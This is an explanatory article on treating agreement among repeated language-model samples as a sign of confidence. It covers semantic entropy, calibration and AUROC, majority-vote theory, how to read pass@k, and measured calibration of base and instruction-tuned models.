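# Agreement across repeated model outputs as a sign of confidence, and how to read pass@k scores

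## Repeated samples, spread and correctness

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), normally choosing each token partly at random. If you ask the same model the same question ten times, you can get ten identical answers, ten different ones, or anything in between. A *sample* is one output that a model generates for a given question with this randomness left on. The *spread* of the samples is how much they differ.

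People read a small spread in a model's answers across repeated samples as a sign that the model is probably right. They also use repeated samples to compute test scores. The best known of these is pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k samples is correct. These two uses are in tension because a wide spread is taken as a sign of doubt but can raise a pass@k score. Both depend on the chance that a single sample answers the question correctly.

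### Why the answers differ

At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model draws one token from that distribution. The software adds the token to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An early draw can greatly affect the answer, because every later distribution depends on it.

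A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at temperature 1. These become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw, keeping either a fixed number of the likeliest (top-k sampling) or the smallest set whose probabilities reach some total (top-p, or nucleus, sampling).

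Repeated outputs often differ even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to changes in server load. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with load, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds. The resulting tiny numerical difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) relays the company's figures for the model Qwen3-235B. A thousand identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 distinct completions, which first diverged around the 103rd token. When the engineers kept the order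 of addition constant, all thousand completions were identical. The methods below create variation deliberately, by sampling at random at a temperature above 0.

### Why people read spread as confidence

Measuring the spread of repeated answers requires only the model's outputs, so anyone who can ask the question can do it. A developer could instead inspect the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens, but providers often withhold them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes the error message returned when these probabilities are requested from reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations requires access to those activations, and usually a set of questions with known answers. Asking the model to state its confidence is easy, but Sanz-Guerrero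 and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the answer depends on how the request is phrased. The drawback of repeated sampling is that each sample requires a full run of the model, which could take up to 60,000 tokens in the experiments Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) report in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*.

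The practice goes back to two papers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) wanted to improve a model's answers, not measure its confidence. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning, sampled up to 40 outputs per question, and returned the most common final answer, a method they named self-consistency. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. In a follow-up experiment, they found that the share of samples backing the winning answer rose with accuracy, and suggested using that share to estimate uncertainty.

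They expected this because they hypothesized that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one right answer, while faulty routes are less likely to end in the same place. If so, an answer that many samples reach is probably right. This depends on errors being less likely to agree, since a mistake that many routes share will collect votes just as a correct answer does.

Self-consistency works when answers come from a fixed set, such as numbers or lettered options. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) extended the idea to free text. A model that alternates between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" shows no meaningful uncertainty, because both sentences give the same answer. The paper therefore groups sampled answers by meaning before calculating their entropy, a measure it calls *semantic entropy*.

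### Computing a spread score

In an invented example, someone asks a model ten times what year the Titanic sank. The outputs are "1912" four times, "It sank in 1912" twice, "1911" twice, "The Titanic sank in 1911" once, and "1921" once.

How much the samples vary depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Kuhn and colleagues found that raising the temperature made samples more varied but less accurate, and that their score best separated right from wrong answers at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. Other researchers have used temperatures from 0.4 to 1. Users of commercial models may not be able to choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k settings, and a user in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* reports that GPT-5-nano rejects any temperature except the default of 1. Agreement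 figures from two providers may therefore differ because of the settings as much as the models.

The next step is to extract the final answer from each output and discard the reasoning. Wang and colleagues used a parser that searched for the phrase "The answer is" and, for arithmetic, took the first number after it. Answers to arithmetic and multiple-choice questions can then be counted.

Free-text answers need to be grouped first. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each *entails* the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. They include the question in the test because a bare answer such as "Paris" makes a claim only as a reply to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" A smaller language model labels a pair of answers as entailment, contradiction or neutral, once in each direction, and the pair counts as equivalent only if both labels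 are entailment. The program compares each new sample with one member of every existing group and opens a new group if none matches. When the researchers labelled 300 outputs by hand, the test was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a supplied passage.

In the Titanic case this leaves three groups: six samples for 1912, three for 1911 and one for 1921. The scores follow by arithmetic.

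| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 6/10 | 0.60 |
| Gap between first and second | 6/10 − 3/10 | 0.30 |
| Entropy | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.90 |
| Entropy score | 1 − 0.90/ln 3 | 0.18 |
| Variance | mean squared distance from the mean, 1912.6 | 8.04 |
| Standard deviation | √8.04 | 2.84 years |

*Agreement* is the share of a question's samples that give its most common answer. It ignores how the other samples are distributed. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024) warn in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* that this can lead to overconfidence. If the samples split evenly among four answers, agreement is still 0.25, although the model has shown no preference among them. The researchers tried two alternatives. One is the gap between the shares of the two most common answers, which is 0 in this example. The other is based on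 entropy, which is 0 when every sample agrees and grows as the samples spread over more answers. They divide the entropy by its largest possible value for the number of distinct answers seen, then subtract the result from 1 so that a higher score means more consistent samples.

Because of that last step, an even split between two answers and an even split among ten both score 0, though most people would call the second more uncertain. Their raw entropies differ, at 0.69 for the first and 2.30 for the second.

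Grouping answers by meaning changes the numbers considerably. Counted as exact strings, the ten Titanic outputs have an agreement of 0.40 and an entropy of 1.47. Kuhn and colleagues give a similar example, in which the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Merging the first two lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33. Their version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to its tokens. When a provider hides those probabilities, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses each group's share of the samples instead, as the table does, and reports similar performance.

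The grouping can also separate answers that agree. Suppose one of the ten outputs had been "15 April 1912". It entails "1912", but "1912" does not entail it, so a strict two-way test puts it in a group of its own. Agreement drops to 0.50 and entropy rises to 1.17, even though the outputs agree on the year as much as before. Farquhar and colleagues met this problem when they asked for the launch date of a television service. Some samples gave the day and others only the year, and the method wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

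*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment test with grouping by distance in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. This may not group answers any better. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared entailment tests and an embedding method with groupings made by people, and all of them scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on three measures for which 1 is a perfect match. Any semantic entropy figure therefore includes some error from the grouping.

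When the answers are numbers, their spread can also be measured by the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, or its square root, the *standard deviation*. Both depend on how far apart the answers are. In the Titanic case, the lone "1921" contributes most of the variance. Changing it to "1913" lowers the standard deviation from 2.84 years to 0.60 but leaves agreement, gap and entropy unchanged. Variance suits forecasts and measurements, where a close answer is nearly right, better than it suits the year of a shipwreck, where 1911 is as wrong as 1921.

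All of these scores are coarse when there are few samples. Agreement can only be 0.5 or 1 with two samples, and it changes in steps of 0.1 with ten.

### Spread of answers and variation in correctness

The figures in the table don't depend on the fact that the Titanic sank in 1912, and they would be the same if it had sunk in 1911. Spread is convenient because we can measure it without knowing the correct answer, but we should be careful with it because, for the same reason, it doesn't measure whether the answers are correct.

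Judging correctness requires an answer key. With one, we can estimate the *success probability* p, the chance that one sample from a given model answers a given question correctly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) estimates p as the fraction of samples at temperature 1 that are correct. In the Titanic case the estimate is 0.6. If each correct sample is marked 1 and each wrong one 0, the marks have a variance of p(1 − p), here 0.24. This variance measures variation in correctness, which can differ greatly from the spread of answers. Ten identical wrong answers have no spread and ten different wrong answers have the most that ten samples allow, but in both cases the estimated p and the variance of the marks are 0.

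Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, measure accuracy and output consistency separately. For a multiple-choice question, accuracy is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. Output consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy over all the options to its maximum possible value, so it doesn't depend on which option is correct. A model that reliably picks the same wrong option scores near 0 on accuracy and near 1 on consistency.

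A wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample is a *self-consistent error*, and no score computed from spread alone can distinguish it from a right answer. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, as when a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. They state that their method does not cover errors learned from faulty training data.

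Several common test scores are based on p. *Pass@1* is the average probability, across a test's questions, that a single sample is correct, which is ordinary accuracy. *Pass@k* is the average probability that at least one of k samples is correct, and *pass^k* is the average probability that all k are correct. A *majority vote* returns the most common answer among k samples, and its accuracy is called maj@k or cons@k. If ten samples give ten different answers and one is correct, the question counts as a success for pass@10, but agreement is only 0.1. Using that correct answer in practice requires a *verifier*, such as a test suite or proof checker, to identify it.

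### Calibration and discrimination

Agreement can be judged as a sign of confidence in two ways, and a score that does well on one can still fail the other.

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers held with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. For agreement, this means collecting all the questions on which, say, six samples in ten concur and checking whether the majority answer is right on 60% of them. One question can't settle it, because calibration is a property of a whole set. A *reliability diagram* shows the result: sort the answers into bins by confidence, then plot the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. A calibrated score lies on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

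ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

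The *Brier score* depends on both properties. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

To see how the properties differ, suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. One confidence score assigns 0.70 to every answer, an example that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also use. A second score assigns 0.99 to the seven right answers and 0.95 to the three wrong ones.

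| | Always 0.70 | 0.99 if right, 0.95 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (one bin from 0.9 to 1) | 0 | 0.28 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated but can't identify errors, because it gives every answer the same value. The rival picks out every error, but anyone who took its numbers at face value would expect almost none. The flat score does better on the Brier score. However, the rival is easy to fix with a few labelled questions, since any cutoff between 0.95 and 0.99 separates right answers from wrong ones, while no adjustment can make the flat score do this. As *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged.

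Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. If 0.95 and 0.99 go into separate bins, the rival's ECE becomes 0.29. The change is small here, but published studies bin predictions differently. Lyu and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin.

A low ECE can also hide large differences between scores. The Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty (*EpiCaR*, 2026). Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each bin departs from the overall accuracy, and it is 0 for the flat score above. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, an internal signal and agreement across samples. The three had nearly the same ECE, between 0.036 and 0.043, but agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated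 confidence. The ECE comparison is rough because the figures come from somewhat different sets of questions.

Researchers disagree about which property to report. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it doesn't show whether the confidence numbers are meaningful. Del and colleagues choose it for nearly the same reason, because agreement is coarse and stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, but neither fault affects AUROC as long as the order is right. Researchers have little choice when they use entropy or standard deviation, since neither is a probability until converted into one.

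Whether calibration or discrimination matters more depends on how the score will be used. A user who must weigh the harm of an error against its likelihood needs a calibrated number, while one who wants to withhold doubtful answers and release the rest needs strong discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71 on a model that errs 25% of the time. To reduce errors to 5%, the user must discard 52% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers discarded falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95.

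## Theory: when agreement should match accuracy

### Bias and variance

Suppose the true value of a quantity is 100 and two models each estimate it many times. Model A's samples average 80, with a standard deviation of 2. Model B's samples average 98, with a standard deviation of 15. Model A's typical error is larger, even though its answers vary less and so look more reliable.

The usual measure of that error is the *mean squared error*, the average of (estimate − truth)². Write X for one sample, t for the true value and m for the mean of all the samples the model would give. The distance from the truth has two parts, X − t = (X − m) + (m − t). Squaring and averaging gives

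average of (X − t)² = average of (X − m)² + 2(m − t) × average of (X − m) + (m − t)²

The middle term is zero, because deviations from a mean average out to zero. This leaves the variance and the square of the *bias*, m − t, which is how far off the model is on average:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

| | Bias² | Variance | Error of one sample | Error of the average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
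| Model A (mean 80, SD 2) | 400 | 4 | 404 | 400.4 |
| Model B (mean 98, SD 15) | 4 | 225 | 229 | 26.5 |

Averaging k independent samples divides the variance by k but leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging ten samples therefore makes model B much more accurate, because its error is mostly variance, but barely helps model A, whose error is mostly bias. The samples alone are enough to estimate the variance, but estimating the bias also requires the true value.

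Bias can make up far more of the squared error than variance does. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, gave language models Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They drew up to 30 samples per question and measured errors in powers of ten. Bias on individual questions made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. A single sample was within a factor of ten of the reference value 31.6% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the average of 30 samples. These figures may exaggerate the bias somewhat, because some of the reference values are implausible and the low sampling temperature of 0.4 will have narrowed the spread.

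### Right and wrong answers

Many questions have answers that are either right or wrong. If we mark each correct sample 1 and each wrong one 0, as before, the marks average p, the success probability. Their squares also average p, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which is p − p², or p(1 − p).

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the variance of its score on one attempt is p(1 − p). This variance is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.0475 at both p = 0.05 and p = 0.95. A model that fails a question 95% of the time therefore scores as consistently as one that gets it right 95% of the time.

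Agreement alone does not show whether an answer is correct. If a model gives one answer in 95% of its samples, p, the share of samples that are correct, is 0.95 if that answer is right and at most 0.05 if it is wrong.

### What a majority vote converges to

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of them approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. The majority vote therefore settles on the model's most likely answer, whether it is right or wrong. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) includes a proof of this for models that reason before answering, where an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of every line of reasoning that ends in it.

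The vote settles faster when the most likely answer has a bigger lead. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound. If the model has n possible answers and the likeliest leads the runner-up by a margin γ, a vote among k samples returns the likeliest answer with probability at least

1 − (n − 1)e^(−kγ²/2)

With three possible answers and a margin of 0.2, for example, 250 samples guarantee a probability of at least 98.6%. The bound is cautious, and a vote will often need fewer samples. Under this bound, halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed.

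That formula does not include the correct answer. A question with two possible answers, with ties broken at random, illustrates what this means for accuracy. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses p = 0.6 as an example, and p = 0.4 swaps the two answers' probabilities.

| Samples in the vote | Vote is right if p = 0.6 | Vote is right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
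| 10 | 73% | 27% |
| 40 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 98% | 2% |

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the samples. The same paper points out that an answer appearing in only 20% of samples wins if all the wrong answers differ from one another.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, found many such cases. They analysed 256 samples from a small Meta model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time and the vote was right on 45% of the problems, but p was above one half on only 20%. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems the model usually gets wrong, where the errors were scattered enough for the right answer to get the most votes. The vote's accuracy levelled off at about 64 samples.

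When a model's most likely answer to a problem is wrong, taking more samples makes the majority vote less accurate. A vote over a few samples sometimes returns the right answer by luck, but a vote over many almost never does. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) warns that if the right answer is the most likely one on most test questions, larger votes can raise the average score while lowering accuracy on the rest. Developers who use the majority vote as a training reward face the same risk.

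Voting helps most when the right answer is the most common one but many samples still miss it, and it adds little when p is close to 0 or 1. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 13 models to give their final answer before any explanation. On the GSM8K word problems, the models averaged 34.3% with one sample and 34.1% with a vote among five. In the original self-consistency experiment, where the model reasoned first, voting added about 18 points on the same test. The models and settings differ, but the contrast fits the theory if errors scatter more when a model reasons first.

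*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) works out how scattered errors must be for agreement to prove an answer right. Suppose no wrong answer accounts for more than 1/L of a question's wrong samples. Then no wrong answer can have more than 1/L of all the samples, so any answer with a larger share must be right. If L is 2, agreement above 0.5 is enough. If all the wrong samples give the same answer, L is 1 and even unanimous agreement proves nothing.

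They estimated L for three models that read charts, using eight redrawn versions of each chart instead of repeated samples. Where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, so one wrong answer typically made up 67% to 75% of the wrong answers. Agreement would have to exceed that level to rule out a typical error, and be higher still to rule out errors more concentrated on one answer. Estimating L requires an answer key, so a user has to assume that a threshold found on one set of questions applies to others.

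### The sampling error of agreement

So far we have treated the model's answer probabilities as known. In practice we estimate them from a few samples. If an answer's true share is s, its observed share among k independent samples has a standard error of

√(s(1 − s)/k)

If the true share is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14 with ten samples and 0.065 with fifty. Ten samples could therefore easily give an observed share of 0.5 or 0.9. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 84 samples.

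Unanimity is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because a model that sometimes gives other answers can still give the same one in every sample. If a model gives an answer 80% of the time, five samples will all agree on it 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and ten samples will do so 11% of the time.

The formula assumes that samples are independent for a given question. Bay and Yearick checked something close to this by comparing five separate sessions on the same problems. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions little more than chance would produce.

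Small samples also push agreement upwards. We pick the most common answer after seeing the samples, so we tend to pick one that came up more often than its true probability. Suppose a model gives each of two answers exactly half the time. Two samples match half the time, for an agreement of 1, and differ half the time, for an agreement of 0.5, so observed agreement averages 0.75. With ten samples it averages 0.62, still above the true figure of 0.5. If each of the two answers is right on half of such questions, the model is perfectly calibrated, but a ten-sample test would make it look overconfident by 12 points.

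Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, analyses this bias for yes-or-no questions and finds it largest when the answers split evenly. For a fixed number of model calls, Nowak favours estimating average consistency over a whole task by scaling both the number of questions and the number of samples per question with the square root of the number of calls.

Khanbayov and Kurban suggest counting matching pairs instead. The share of pairs that match is an unbiased estimate of the probability that two samples agree, whatever the number of samples. In the Titanic example, 18 of the 45 possible pairs match, which gives 0.40. This isn't directly comparable to the agreement of 0.60, because it estimates the sum of the squared answer probabilities, while agreement estimates the largest probability.

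Another difficulty is that the samples may not yet include a strong rival answer. *CITE* (2026) presents a statistical test for whether there are enough samples to call an answer the model's most likely one, allowing for rivals that have not yet appeared. An answer that passes the test may still be false.

### When disagreement equals error

There is one condition under which spread does measure error. Take a set of questions on which a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. Suppose also that the more common answer is right on 70% of these questions and the less common one on the other 30%. Then:

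- a random sample is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so it is wrong 42% of the time;
- two random samples match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so they differ 42% of the time.

The two rates are equal because each answer is right as often as the model gives it. This is a strong form of calibration because it covers every answer, not only the most common one. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves the general result for neural network classifiers. If networks from repeated runs of one training procedure are, taken together, calibrated for every class, the average rate at which two of them disagree equals their average error rate.

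Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion about bias and variance in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*. They show that squared bias roughly equals variance for a well-calibrated classifier, so low variance would imply low error. They then trained many copies of image classifiers and measured both quantities for each image. The two matched closely on images the networks classified correctly, but squared bias was larger than variance on misclassified images, so variance understated the error there.

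Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the equality may have little practical use. They show that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when we would want to rely on it. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, which measuring disagreement was meant to avoid. Relying on the equality therefore requires an independent reason to expect calibration.

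### Why a language model might be calibrated

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why agreement should match accuracy in *base models*, which have learned only to predict the next token of existing text. It isn't obvious that this training should produce calibrated answers, because it favours giving high probability to the exact words that come next, while agreement depends on what whole answers mean.

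The Apple researchers connect the two with a *collapsing function*, which is any rule that assigns each possible output for a question to one of a finite number of classes. For the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one class and "Rome" into another. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs in it. The model's confidence is the probability of its most likely class, which agreement estimates. A model may be calibrated under one collapsing function but not another.

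Now suppose that a base model has 70% confidence on some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Training lowers the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the text that actually followed). There is an easy way to lower it here: on those questions, reduce the probability of every text in the likeliest class until the class as a whole has 60%. The part of the loss that depends on the split between that class and the others is

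- before: −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696
- after: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

The rest of the loss stays the same, because the relative probabilities don't change among texts in the class or among those outside it. A simple adjustment can therefore improve a miscalibrated model.

The paper's theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of the following kind lowers its loss. The adjustment sets a number τ between −1 and 1 based only on the model's confidence c on a question, multiplies the probability of every text in the most likely class by e^τ, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, τ is −0.44.

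The reason is short. On questions with confidence c and accuracy a, the adjustment changes the average loss by

ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − aτ

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a, so a small negative τ lowers the loss if confidence exceeds accuracy, and a small positive τ lowers it if accuracy exceeds confidence. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and no value of τ lowers the loss because the curve bends upwards everywhere. An approximate version has also been proved, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if these adjustments could lower its loss only slightly.

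### Predicting the answer before writing it

To explain why training would find such adjustments, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a base model ends training with no easy-to-learn improvements left. This assumption is fairly modest, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible one. Calibration then depends on whether the adjustments are easy to learn.

The difficulty is that a model writes one token at a time. To make a Paris-type answer less likely, it has to change the probabilities of its very first token, before any answer exists. Let g be the probability that the finished answer will fall in the likeliest class, given the text so far and a candidate for the next token. The adjustment then amounts to multiplying that token's probability by

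1 − g + g·e^τ

and rescaling. Take the example again, where e^τ is 0.64. If the candidate is "Paris", g is close to 1 and the multiplier is about 0.64. If it is "Rome", g is close to 0 and the multiplier is about 1. If it is "The", which leaves the answer open, g is still about 0.7 and the multiplier is 0.75. Rescaling divides everything by 0.75, so "The" keeps its old probability, "Paris" loses some and "Rome" gains some.

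A model can do this only if it can work out g at each point, including the start, where it must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It doesn't need to predict which answer is correct.

The links in this argument have different levels of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Calibration is equivalent to a loss that no adjustment of this kind can lower | Proved |
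| Training leaves no improvement that is easy for the model to learn | Assumed; earlier work proved a weaker result |
| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Conjectured; the paper proves only that a small circuit can compute them from g and the original token probabilities |
| A base model that can predict its own answers is calibrated | Supported by experiments |

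The circuit proof shows that a simple way to make the adjustment exists, but not that training would find it.

Even if every step holds, the conclusion applies only to questions that resemble the training text. The researchers say miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, would be consistent with their theory, since a model that accurately predicts what people write will repeat their common mistakes. The theory also covers only the most likely answer. The researchers consider calibration for every answer too strong to expect in general, so their result doesn't establish the condition under which disagreement equals error.

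The theory also requires sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's own probabilities. Suppose the answers are single tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. At temperature 0.5 these become 0.84 and 0.16, but the more likely answer is right no more often than before. A calibrated model can therefore look overconfident when sampled at a lower temperature.

### Tests on base and tuned models

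If the theory is right, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Calibration may fail after training with other objectives, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of accurate predictions of text. It may also fail when a model reasons step by step, because the model often can't predict its answer in advance.

Nakkiran and colleagues checked this with over 650 evaluations. They used models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions (the latter are trained further to follow requests). The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K; OpenMathInstruct-2, whose mathematics problems are mostly harder than GSM8K's; TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions; and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be difficult for OpenAI's models.

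The researchers drew 50 samples for each question at temperature 1, using a prompt with five example questions and answers. The examples led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the mathematics problems only, with step-by-step reasoning. A program extracted the final answers, using another language model where the wording varied. They then compared the most common answer's share of the samples with its accuracy, using a version of expected calibration error that smooths over nearby confidence values instead of sorting them into bins.

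Nearly all the base models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probability of a single token. On this evidence, a weak base model can be as well calibrated as a strong one, because it gets more questions wrong but its samples also agree less.

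Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. To look at the effect of different kinds of tuning, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B:

- the base model;
- a version with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example responses using the same loss as in its original training;
- a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones.

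The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated. This fits the theory, which links calibration to cross-entropy loss but not to the DPO objective. It also suggests that learning to follow instructions doesn't cause the miscalibration. In the abstract of the paper's conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute miscalibration to instruction tuning in general, a broader claim than this comparison supports. However, the comparison covers only one family of models.

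The researchers also tested whether models are better calibrated when they can predict their own answers. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models and three answer styles, they trained a small add-on (a *LoRA adapter*) to produce, from a GSM8K question alone, the same distribution of final answers as the model's 50 samples. Where the adapter matched the distribution closely, the original model tended to be well calibrated. The poor matches and large calibration errors came from the step-by-step answers and from the smallest model's full-sentence answers. This is better evidence for the theory than the calibration results alone because it measures the proposed cause, but it is still a correlation across 15 cases from one model family and one dataset.

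### Why reasoning can make agreement too low

Base models that were calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately became miscalibrated when they reasoned first. A model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it, so training can't correct its confidence the way it does for immediate answers.

The base models were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, yet its share of the samples was well below 100%. For example, if a model reaches the right answer in 70% of its samples on every problem and makes a different mistake in each of the others, the majority vote is always right, but agreement is only 70%. Read as confidence in the majority answer, that is 30 percentage points too low.

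In this example, agreement of 0.7 is an accurate confidence score for a single sample, which is right 70% of the time. A user who asks once and a user who takes the vote of 50 samples should therefore have different confidence in their answers, even if they see the same agreement.

Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. For such models, we can't tell from the theory whether an agreement of 0.7 is too high or too low. The only way to find out is to test the model on questions with known answers.

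## Measured calibration on questions with known answers

### The first large tests

The SimpleQA test has 4,326 questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010, each with one agreed answer. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's models the same question 100 times at temperature 1 and compared the most common answer's share of the samples with its accuracy. In every model, accuracy rose with that share. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the share and the accuracy were roughly equal. The smaller models, o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, were less well calibrated than their larger counterparts.

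The design of the test affects these results in opposite directions. The researchers matched answers as exact strings, so "Michio Sugeno" and "Professor Michio Sugeno" would count as different answers, which makes agreement look lower than it is. A question entered the set only if at least one of four trial answers, mostly from versions of GPT-4, was wrong, which removed many questions that such models get right every time. Answers with high agreement are therefore probably right less often on SimpleQA than on ordinary questions.

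Lyu and colleagues tested eight models on reasoning instead of factual recall, using nine datasets of word problems, multi-step questions, planning tasks and puzzles about relationships. They drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4 and calculated three measures: agreement, the gap between the two most common answers, and the entropy score. They then compared these with other confidence measures. The table gives Brier scores for five of the models. Lower is better, and giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

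| Model | Agreement | Gap | Entropy score | Best other measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.232 | 0.235 | 0.241 | 0.474 (token probabilities) |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 (token probabilities) |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 (model judges its own answer) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 (stated confidence) |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 (stated confidence) |

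All three scores beat the alternatives, and the differences among them are small. For LLaMA-7B, though, agreement was barely better than a constant 0.5.

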